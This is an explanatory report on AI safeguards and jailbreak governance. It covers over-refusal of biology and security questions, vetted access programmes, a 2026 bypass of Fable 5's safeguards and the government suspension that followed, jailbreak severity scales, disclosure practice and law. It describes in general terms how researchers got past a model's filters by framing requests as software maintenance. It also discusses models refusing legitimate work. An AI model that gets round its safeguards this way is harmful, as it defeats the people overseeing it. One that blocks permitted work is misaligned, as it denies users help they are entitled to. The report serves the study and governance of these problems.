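When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it restricted biology much more broadly, deliberately blocking almost all biology questions, including many that were almost certainly harmless. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the alternative was to delay the release for weeks or months while the company refined its classifier. Users in other fields got the model sooner, but the restrictions mostly affected biologists.

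When the classifier flags a biology question sent to Fable 5, a less capable model, Claude Opus 5, answers instead. This makes a false alarm less disruptive than a flat refusal would, but the user still doesn't get the better model's answer. In August Anthropic retrained the classifier on more detailed rules about what to allow, and in Anthropic's tests biology questions went to the weaker model about 85% less often. Patients asking about symptoms or laboratory results should benefit most. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so Anthropic does not consider Fable 5 usable for professional biology research or drug development.

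The company itself gives an example of why this is a serious loss. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, after isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. An early request for help with such a project might have looked like work on a poison.

Security professionals have a similar problem, because they must find a flaw before they can repair it and may have to prove that an attacker could exploit it. A request to analyse a vulnerable program looks the same whether the program belongs to the user or to somebody else. Many defenders have faced high refusal rates across leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* warns that users doing routine security work should expect frequent switches to another model.

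Anthropic charges users for some requests that its biology classifier blocks before the model has written anything, because free refusals would make it cheaper to probe the safeguards. Biologists with legitimate requests can therefore be charged when the classifier blocks them by mistake, though Anthropic says this classifier is among those with the lowest false-alarm rates.

### Who gets a less restricted model

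In a vetted access programme, a company checks a customer's identity and purpose before offering a model that refuses less. If the checks keep out most malicious users, $\pi$ falls and the company can relax its filter with less risk. But attackers have more reason to apply than most people, so weak checks could leave the programme with a higher share of malicious users than the general public has.

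Vetted users can lose access to a model even if they have done nothing wrong. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, only to a small number of partners it had selected and vetted, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. It was planning to admit more businesses in June 2026 when it suspended its newest models, which also cut off existing security customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026).

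Security workers whose defensive projects trigger refusals on Anthropic's Opus models can now apply to its Cyber Verification Program. The company's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals in that field versions of Mythos, Opus and Sonnet with looser limits on biology.

OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two tiers, Blue and Red. Ordinary customers can already use OpenAI's models to review code and patch flaws. Blue members get fewer refusals from the general models for verified defensive work. Approved users can also use GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model that is less likely to refuse higher-risk tasks. In one OpenAI test of developing a flaw into a working attack, the general model GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access did best under the standard limit on turns. The general model was therefore already very capable, and vetting largely determined who could use that ability.

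Applicants may have to describe their organisation, its security skills and the work they want to do, and OpenAI does not approve everyone. It considers identity, risk, intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen the wider security ecosystem. Large customers may undergo an organisation-wide check, and individuals may have to verify their identity. Members may work only on systems they own, operate or have permission to test. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* also reports that OpenAI monitors use and requires legal attestations.

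These checks establish identity better than purpose. A dishonest employee of a respectable company could pass, and a thief could steal a member's access keys, as suspected members of ShinyHunters did with other customers' keys. A signed promise mostly deters people with a job or reputation to lose. But vetting gives the AI company a name to connect with suspicious activity, which makes misuse riskier than from an anonymous account.

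Large companies have an advantage in getting access. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* lists Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco, Sophos and Cloudflare among the partners. OpenAI lets partners build the models into services for their clients, so a small business can benefit without applying. Individuals can apply too, but a student or a volunteer who maintains free software may struggle to show how they would strengthen the wider ecosystem, and the volunteer's software is exposed to attack whether or not they qualify.

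Other people cannot apply at all because Anthropic blocks access from their countries, which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Honest doctors there have no official way to prove their purpose. Researchers at small institutions elsewhere may lack the paperwork that a university or drug company can provide, even if they study diseases that larger laboratories neglect.

### Whose norms a model enforces

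A refusal is a mistake only relative to some rule about what the model should have answered, and the developer usually writes that rule. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec and Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude, which describe how their models should behave. Users can compare companies by these documents and complain when a model departs from them, but publication does not give users a say in the rules. The documents also do not always fully describe how a product will behave.

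Users who do not know about a restriction may take a deliberately weakened answer for the best the model can do, instead of switching to another model. At launch, for example, Fable 5 had hidden limits on help with developing advanced language models. After AI researchers objected, Anthropic apologised and decided to make the limits visible (Fortune, 2026).

Governments also dispute developers' rules. According to Built In, the US government repeatedly asked Anthropic to remove safeguards that limited Claude's use in some defence and surveillance work, and Anthropic refused. They disagreed mainly over mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. President Trump then banned federal use of Claude, but a judge blocked the ban in March 2026, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*.

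The government's supporters can argue that officials who answer to voters should decide how a country defends itself. Anthropic's supporters can reply that a supplier may decline a job, and that domestic surveillance is one of the areas where governments most need limits. Neither argument settles who should write the rules for everyone else, but the dispute shows that a developer's norms can restrict a state as well as a private customer.

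Weidener and colleagues cite research that found Chinese models much more likely than others to refuse politically sensitive questions in Chinese. Such a refusal may follow the developer's rules exactly while denying the user an ordinary account of history. For biology questions, Weidener and colleagues found no clear difference between American and Asian models, although they compared only ten American models with six Asian ones. A model's developer predicted how often it refused much better than its region did.

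Models can respond differently to the same request in another language. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya et al., 2026) extended Scale AI's benchmark to Korean and moved some scenarios from American to Korean institutions. Models generally gave less harmful content in Korean than in English, though for some of them a Korean setting partly offset this effect. With direct requests instead of jailbreaks, the gap between the languages shrank for closed models and reversed for open-weight ones. Jailbreaks that worked less well in Korean may therefore explain part of the apparent caution.

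A model tuned for local conditions may also become too cautious. Lee and colleagues cite another Korean benchmark, on which the Korean model HyperCLOVA X resisted attacks best on culturally specific questions but also refused most often. Local training can teach a model more about what causes offence or danger in a country, but it does not settle which local norms the model should enforce or what it should do when citizens disagree.

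Some rules protect users from their own choices. In a test on controlled substances that Weidener and colleagues describe, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 73% of the questions, while a Mistral model tried to answer all of them. An adult who asks how two drugs interact may be the only person at risk, and a refusal could leave them to guess. The argument for answering is weaker if the user may be a child or in distress, and a chatbot often cannot tell whether they are.

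Stronger safeguards also reduce privacy. Anthropic's automated checks on every request to Fable 5 cover everything the model reads, including files, saved memory and material from connected services. A user can therefore trigger a block with a document that somebody else wrote. Users who want vetted access must give up anonymity, which may be a minor inconvenience for a bank's security team but dangerous for a dissident investigating spyware on a phone.

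Companies may treat attempts at privacy as suspicious. Anthropic investigated the account of a bird flu researcher who had used a random username, a private email service and a rented server, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude thwarted bioweapon research from state-sponsored actors*. Many ordinary people who dislike being tracked would take the same precautions as a careful spy. Hiding one's location is particularly weak evidence of malice in a country where people must do so to use Claude.

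There is still a good argument for some monitoring. The people behind one of the banned biology accounts repeatedly tried to return through services that keep no record of conversations. Such services have legitimate customers, including firms with confidential documents, but they leave investigators little to examine after an attack. A company could limit the intrusion by keeping only flagged conversations and deleting them after a fixed period, but it would then have more trouble noticing a project spread over months of harmless-looking questions.

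### Narrow limits or broad ones

The false-alarm arithmetic gives a rough test for when a filter is worth having. Let $p$ be the chance that a flagged request is malicious, $H$ the harm that blocking a malicious request prevents, and $C$ the cost of blocking an honest one. Blocking does more good than harm if

$$pH>(1-p)C$$

In the general chatbot example, $p$ is about 1 in 527, so $H$ must be more than 526 times $C$. For a weapon that could kill thousands of people, $H$ might be millions of times larger than $C$, even if the block only slightly reduces the chance of an attack. For crude jokes or a heated political argument, $H$ would almost never be large enough.

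The burden on legitimate users is the main argument for setting strict limits on a few severe harms and looser ones elsewhere. People with very different politics can agree that a chatbot should not help with nerve agents, so such limits also avoid most disputes over norms. Anthropic's safety leader Alexandra Sanderford accepts "some over-refusal out of an abundance of caution" in biology, according to Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI's executives have been reluctant to refuse large numbers of biology questions because public health workers and drug researchers rely on the answers.

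Both positions have some merit, since delays to medical research can also lead to deaths. $H$ is also smaller than it first appears if the attacker can get the same help from another model. A restriction aimed at one severe harm can still block many legitimate users, as it did when Fable 5 turned away almost every biologist to stop a handful of possible weapon makers.

One argument for broader limits is that most recorded misuse involves fraud, hacking, harassment and sexual images rather than weapons of mass destruction. Safeguards against catastrophes alone would do little for the victims. Each case does less damage than a biological attack would, but there are many more of them, and because a higher share of requests in these areas is malicious, each flag is more likely to be correct.

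How easily a filter can recognise a harm matters as much as how severe the harm is. Few people have a good reason to ask for a sexual image of a real person who has not consented, so a filter can block these requests with little effect on legitimate users. But a fraudulent invoice reminder looks like an honest one, so a filter strict enough to stop it would also block much ordinary business correspondence. Checking for patterns across an account makes more sense for this kind of fraud, although the company must then keep and examine more of what its customers write.

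## How developers and governments respond when a safeguard fails

When someone gets past a safeguard, the developer has to judge how dangerous this is and decide whether to repair the safeguard, restrict the model or do nothing. A government may judge the danger differently. In June 2026, such a disagreement led to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 going offline for more than two weeks.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

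Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, which went only to a small group of vetted partners. The two share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. According to Fortune, Anthropic had at first considered models of this class too dangerous to release because they are so good at finding software flaws, but it now believed the new safeguards would keep malicious users from exploiting those skills. Anthropic writes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that in the month before launch it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the problem.

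On Thursday evening, Amazon told the administration that its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards by phrasing their requests as ordinary software maintenance. Fable 5 had identified several vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. Amazon's role is surprising because it is a major investor in Anthropic. It would not discuss the call, but said that governments often ask it about security risks because it is a large cloud provider.

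Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and cited a national security threat without giving details. Another source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government about the release several times beforehand and heard no objection. At about 5.30 p.m. the White House sent a letter putting both models under export controls, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

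Export controls limit what a company may supply to foreigners, including those living in the United States. The order therefore shut out America's allies and many of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic could not immediately and reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the order as the first use of such powers to restrict an AI model.

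On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks over 99% of attempts to use the technique Amazon found, but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1, came out on 1 September with adjusted safety interventions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

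### Whether the bypass was dangerous

Anthropic argued that Amazon's researchers had obtained only what an attacker could get elsewhere. Weaker models it tested, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic also said that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

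Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and built Microsoft's first bug bounty, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. In her view, the researchers had asked questions that software defenders would normally ask, and defenders need AI models to answer them to keep up with attackers.

The administration considered the bypass a threat to national security. According to CNAS, the administration called the source of the report a "highly credible trusted partner", whereas Anthropic initially said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated. An official added that the administration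 didn't see other companies' models as comparable threats because none had reached the level of Mythos.

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Anthropic's comparison is good evidence about the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, but much weaker evidence about what else the technique could have uncovered. To find that out, testers would have to try it on flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. The comparison may also overstate the weaker models' abilities if Anthropic showed them the faulty code directly, because finding a flaw in a short passage is easier than finding it in a large program.

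Anthropic's other argument depends on how it sets its classifiers. It deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this band a safety margin. In a simplified version, each request has a danger score $d$, the classifier blocks everything scoring at least $\tau$, and seriously harmful requests begin at a higher score $h$. A jailbreak that makes every request look less dangerous by an amount $\delta$ gets a request through if

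$$d-\delta<\tau,\quad\text{or equivalently}\quad d<\tau+\delta$$

If $\delta$ is at most $h-\tau$, the jailbreak unlocks only requests inside the margin, none of which are seriously harmful. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and judges that all the jailbreaks reported by the end of June fall inside it. Real disguises work better on some requests than on others, so a jailbreak that looks minor in one test could unlock more harmful requests in another.

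The exploit code does not fit easily within that margin. Anthropic divides cyber requests into four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual-use, low-risk dual-use and benign. It classes exploit development as high-risk dual-use, which Fable 5 should block, and finding flaws that other models can find as low-risk dual-use. Amazon's researchers therefore got at least one output of a kind that Anthropic meant to withhold. Anthropic can reasonably call the result harmless, because defenders also write such demonstrations and this one was apparently easy to produce, but it is harder to argue that the safeguard worked as intended.

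Opus 4.8 now answers the requests to Fable 5 that the new classifier blocks. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration, so if Anthropic is right about the danger, the repair inconvenienced programmers and barely hindered attackers. The repair mattered if the administration is right, because it might also stop attackers from using the technique to reach abilities that Opus 4.8 lacks.

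### Two scales for grading jailbreaks

In early July Anthropic published a draft scale, written with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, for settling such arguments. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes. Capability gain, $g$, is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. Breadth, $b$, is how many kinds of target or task it works on, and is zero if it works on only a single vulnerability. Ease of weaponisation, $w$, is how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn the technique into an attack. Discoverability, $d$, is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. It gets the maximum score if the technique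 is public, and zero if finding it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential.

The assessors add the four scores and look up the level for the total, but only if there is some capability gain:

$$\text{CJS level}\;\begin{cases}=0 & \text{if } g=0\\[2pt] \ge \text{level}(g+b+w+d) & \text{if } g>0\end{cases}$$

The second line has an inequality because assessors may raise the calculated level but never lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has already exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, if a fix is unlikely soon, or if an attacker could combine the jailbreak with another known weakness. A jailbreak that produces many wrong answers among the right ones gets a lower score for capability gain, because the attacker must be expert enough to tell which are right.

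Mitchell (2026) describes examples from both ends of the CJS scale in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safeguards across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4. A harmless example of a database attack, like those in common tutorials, rates CJS-0.

How much capability a jailbreak adds depends on when it is used. Log4Shell was a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model to find the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, and rates the jailbreak as severe. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

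The Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. It closely resembles Anthropic's draft and also covers only cyber misuse. Each of its four components gets a score from 0 to 3, and the total leads to a final rating, which Tom's Hardware reports ranges from low to critical.

| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models or tools | Similar to the model with no safeguards |
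| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of cyber work |
| Ease of deployment | An expert must steer the model throughout | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense, privileged access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

Capability gain sets both the minimum and the maximum for the rest of the rating. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak scored zero can still be harmful, and that the developer should then handle it through its usage policies and ordinary security ratings. The Forum invited comments until 21 December 2026, according to Kumari in *Explained*, and advised against relying on the framework in the meantime.

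### The Amazon finding on both scales

The two sides could agree on almost everything about the Amazon finding and still rate it very differently. The scores below are illustrative and use the Forum's scale.

| Component | On Anthropic's assumptions | On the administration's assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 3 |
| Capability scope | 1 | 1 |
| Ease of deployment | 2 | 2 |
| Ease of discovery | 2 | 2 |
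| Total | 5, but no gain | 8 out of 12 |

The scope score is low because the researchers mainly showed one kind of task, finding flaws. The technique was simple to use, but an attacker would still have to turn a flaw into an attack. The score for ease of discovery is fairly high because Amazon's researchers found the technique within about two days of the release. That score would now be 3 because the press has reported the wording.

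On Anthropic's assumptions, the capability gain is zero, which keeps the finding at the bottom of the scale whatever it scores on the other three components. On Anthropic's own scale, a zero also ends the scoring at once, and the finding is rated CJS-0. On the administration's assumptions, capability gain alone adds three points, and the limit no longer applies. A shared scale would therefore not have settled the argument in June, but it would have shown officials and Anthropic that they needed to establish the capability gain.

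Testers could have measured the gain from the jailbreak by giving jailbroken Fable 5, Mythos 5 without safeguards and several weaker public models the same set of unfamiliar programs to check for flaws. The gain would be close to zero if jailbroken Fable 5 found only what the weaker models found, and close to 3 if it came near to Mythos 5. A result in between would still need judgement, since finding one additional flaw in a hundred programs may be trivial or disastrous depending on the flaw.

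### Developers as authors of the rules

Anthropic had an obvious conflict of interest when it published its scale. Weeks earlier, it had argued in a dispute that a jailbreak produced no capability gain, and the scale's first rule gives such jailbreaks the lowest possible level. Amazon also had a conflict of interest, because it had reported the jailbreak, invested in Anthropic and helped draft the scale. Techzine, a technology news site, warns that customers and competitors could be locked into rules that suit their author, and that large developers could shape regulation in their own favour.

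The rule is still sensible, because a jailbreak that provides no capability gain, which is close to what earlier sections called uplift, is a poor reason to switch off a widely used product. People who don't sell models have reached similar views. CNAS proposes four axes, one of which is how dangerous the unlocked content is and whether it was already available. The others are how many subjects the jailbreak covers, how many people could obtain it, and whether it works only in a single exchange or also through long tasks that an agent carries out alone. Neither developer's scale has a separate axis for that last distinction, although it matters a great deal for hacking.

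Not every scale treats availability elsewhere as a reason to lower the score. The bug-bounty programme 0DIN, which pays researchers for jailbreaks in many companies' models, uses the formula in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*:

$$\text{score}=10\,(0.25\,V+0.15\,M+0.30\,R+0.30\,F)$$

$V$ is the share of companies affected, $M$ the share of models, $R$ the share of forbidden subjects the jailbreak can be adapted to, and $F$ the quality of the output. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak that affects three of five companies and seven of ten models, covers two of three subjects and gives output of 80% quality scores 6.95 out of 10. A jailbreak scores higher under this formula when it gets the same forbidden answers from more companies' models, but under Anthropic's scale those other models can be the reason it scores zero. 0DIN's approach suits a programme that sorts hundreds of submissions a month,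 whereas Anthropic's is better for deciding whether one company should withdraw one model.

The developers' approach has a weakness when safeguards are poor everywhere. In an example from Tom's Hardware, jailbreaking a model to overload a website scores low because an attacker could instead hire a black-market service or use another language model with fewer safeguards. As with uplift, comparing each model with badly protected competitors can hide how much attackers gain from all of them together.

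The choice of comparison could also bias the result. In June Anthropic chose the weaker models, ran the tests and announced the result itself. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, support a shared scale but object that developers grade jailbreaks themselves, often by unpublished rules. They argue that developers have a reason to understate severity because they like to advertise that their models survived outside testing. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, and Rich Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself. Both want independent experts to hear appeals and developers to publish how often they overrule those experts.

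The Frontier Model Forum's framework has wider backing than Anthropic's draft, but it also comes from the industry. OpenAI was not among the partners Anthropic named in June, but it founded the Forum in 2023 with Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The Forum's earlier report, *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), drew on discussions among experts from member companies. Developers know the attacks and models better than almost anyone, so a scale written without them would probably be worse. It would be safer if developers helped write the rules and someone else applied them.

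### How researchers report a jailbreak

The practice in ordinary software is to warn the maker before publishing a flaw. Since 1988 the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has supported this by coordinating repairs when a maker does not respond or a flaw affects several companies. Researchers who find a jailbreak have fewer options. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, in August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a definite route for reporting jailbreaks.

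Researchers can report safeguard flaws involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons through bug bounties, which pay for such reports. Anthropic runs a standing bounty for universal jailbreaks that get past its constitutional classifiers, and occasionally uses it to test classifiers before release. Researchers must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids them to discuss a jailbreak outside the programme without permission, even after the flaw is fixed. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

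Keeping a flaw secret until it is repaired is sensible, but permanent secrecy is much harder to justify because it prevents the public from learning how often safeguards fail and how quickly companies repair them. It may also prevent a researcher from warning another company whose model has the same weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose keeping full prompts and harmful answers confidential, but letting researchers describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed delay. They would also let researchers inform governments and other affected developers.

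The programme Anthropic launched after the suspension, for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, already comes close to this. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and tell other companies. However, the programme pays nothing, and Anthropic has itself argued that researchers may be tempted to sell jailbreaks on the black market if no legitimate, well-paid channel exists. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between Anthropic's cyber and weapons programmes to outside pressure, since the government had intervened over cyber.

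Other large developers offer less. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws, where they have them. Google believes that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, so it relies on the feedback buttons in its products. Users can label an answer unsafe with these buttons but cannot explain the method that produced it. SpaceXAI provides an email address, which Barton-Cooper used in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak. The report included evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, but Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

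A company may have a legal reason to ignore such reports. If it records a danger and fails to remove it, a victim could later use the record to show negligence. Researchers face legal risks too, because the only way to test a safeguard is to request forbidden material, which breaks the developer's terms of use. Many software companies promise not to pursue researchers who test in good faith, a protection called safe harbour. This protection may not cover jailbreaks if the company has excluded them from its security programme, so a researcher who tests for them could lose an account or face a lawsuit.

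Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would accept reports all year, grade them by one published standard and notify every affected developer at once. It would also pay researchers from a fund that developers finance, and publish figures on how long repairs take. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities took a first step by releasing FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models into the CERT Coordination Center's existing process but still depends on developers choosing to respond.

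CNAS wants the government to do much of this work. CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive reports, reproduce each attack, try it on other companies' models and judge its severity before anyone decides on a response. The response could range from a simple repair to identity checks or, in the worst cases, withdrawal of the model. Under this process, officials in June could have tested Amazon's finding on weaker models before imposing the export controls.

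### Why a repair may miss variants

When someone reports a jailbreak, the developer first reproduces it and decides how urgent it is. Anthropic has promised to start work on temporary protections as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, and is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels day and night. The developer then collects examples of the attack, usually adds reworded versions, retrains a classifier or the model on them, and checks how many legitimate requests the new version blocks.

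Like adversarial training, such a repair adds new examples that help against attacks like the reported one but may do little against others. CNAS concludes that some weak points will always remain. It adds that AISI's automated attack makes them easier to find, because the attack can use a closed system's responses to identify which changes bring it closer to success.

An average block rate can hide the weak point. Suppose a developer tests a repair on 20 variants of a jailbreak, and the classifier blocks 19 of them 99% of the time and the last one 60% of the time. The average is

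$$\frac{19\times 99\%+60\%}{20}\approx 97\%$$

An attacker who discovers the weak variant will use only that one and get through 40% of the time. Anthropic's figure of over 99% for Fable 5 applies to the technique in Amazon's report, so it does not measure how well the new classifier handles variants. A better test would be to give skilled red-teamers the repaired model and pay them to adapt the old attack.

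Some repairs cover more than the reported attack. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples, and they dispute Google's claim that repairs have to take a long time. A developer can also catch more variants by lowering the threshold for blocking. False alarms rose after Fable 5 returned, which suggests that its repair relied partly on a lower threshold.

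Fixing a weakness in one company's model does not fix it in other companies' models. The Frontier Model Forum has an agreement that lets its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, share information about such weaknesses. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to publish how much they use it.

### What developers have promised and what the law requires

Much of the safety testing that developers describe is voluntary. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve companies had published policies on dangerous abilities in their most advanced models by December 2025. After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic also promised the US government earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. A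 company can usually revise or abandon such promises without a legal penalty, and FAR.AI's Minimal Standard is not binding either.

The European Union imposes the most direct legal duty to test. Under Article 55 of its AI Act, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must conduct and document adversarial testing, reduce the risks they find, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. These duties are separate from the Act's ban on sexual images made without consent.

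Companies can show that they meet the duties by following a voluntary code of practice. METR has written a sample safety framework for an imaginary developer, based largely on drafts of that code. The framework includes independent assessments before and after a model goes on sale, and deadlines for reporting incidents that depend on their severity. The code therefore goes further on outside assessment than Article 55, which requires testing but doesn't specify that an outsider must do it.

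California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they use outside assessors, but the law does not require an independent audit. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

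In April 2026, OpenAI testified in support of Illinois Senate Bill 3444, which would limit developers' liability for mass harm from advanced models. Anthropic opposed the bill from the start, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI retreated after public criticism. Limited liability could make a company less afraid to keep records of jailbreaks, but it would also weaken the company's financial incentive to fix them.

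These incident rules mostly concern harm that has already happened. The EU's definition of a serious incident includes deaths, serious damage to health or property, and disruption of critical infrastructure. California's definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk and certain losses of control over a model. A jailbreak that a researcher finds before anyone misuses it would not normally meet either definition, so a developer that received Amazon's report might have no duty under these rules to tell a regulator.

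The American government had to use export controls against Fable 5. These controls were designed to keep goods and technology from foreigners and contain no test of how dangerous a jailbreak is. One person familiar with the matter told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime", because other companies would not risk a similar order. An official said any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. OpenAI responded by releasing its GPT-5.6 models in stages, according to Techzine.

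Anthropic argues that such decisions need a lasting and transparent process, with rules set in law and applied equally to all leading developers. Equal rules would also benefit Anthropic, which lost more than two weeks of sales of its best public model while its competitors kept selling theirs. In November, GAO's covert tests led to plans for Senate hearings on AI safety. A hearing can put pressure on companies, but only legislation could require them to test for jailbreaks, report the ones they find or allow outside audits.
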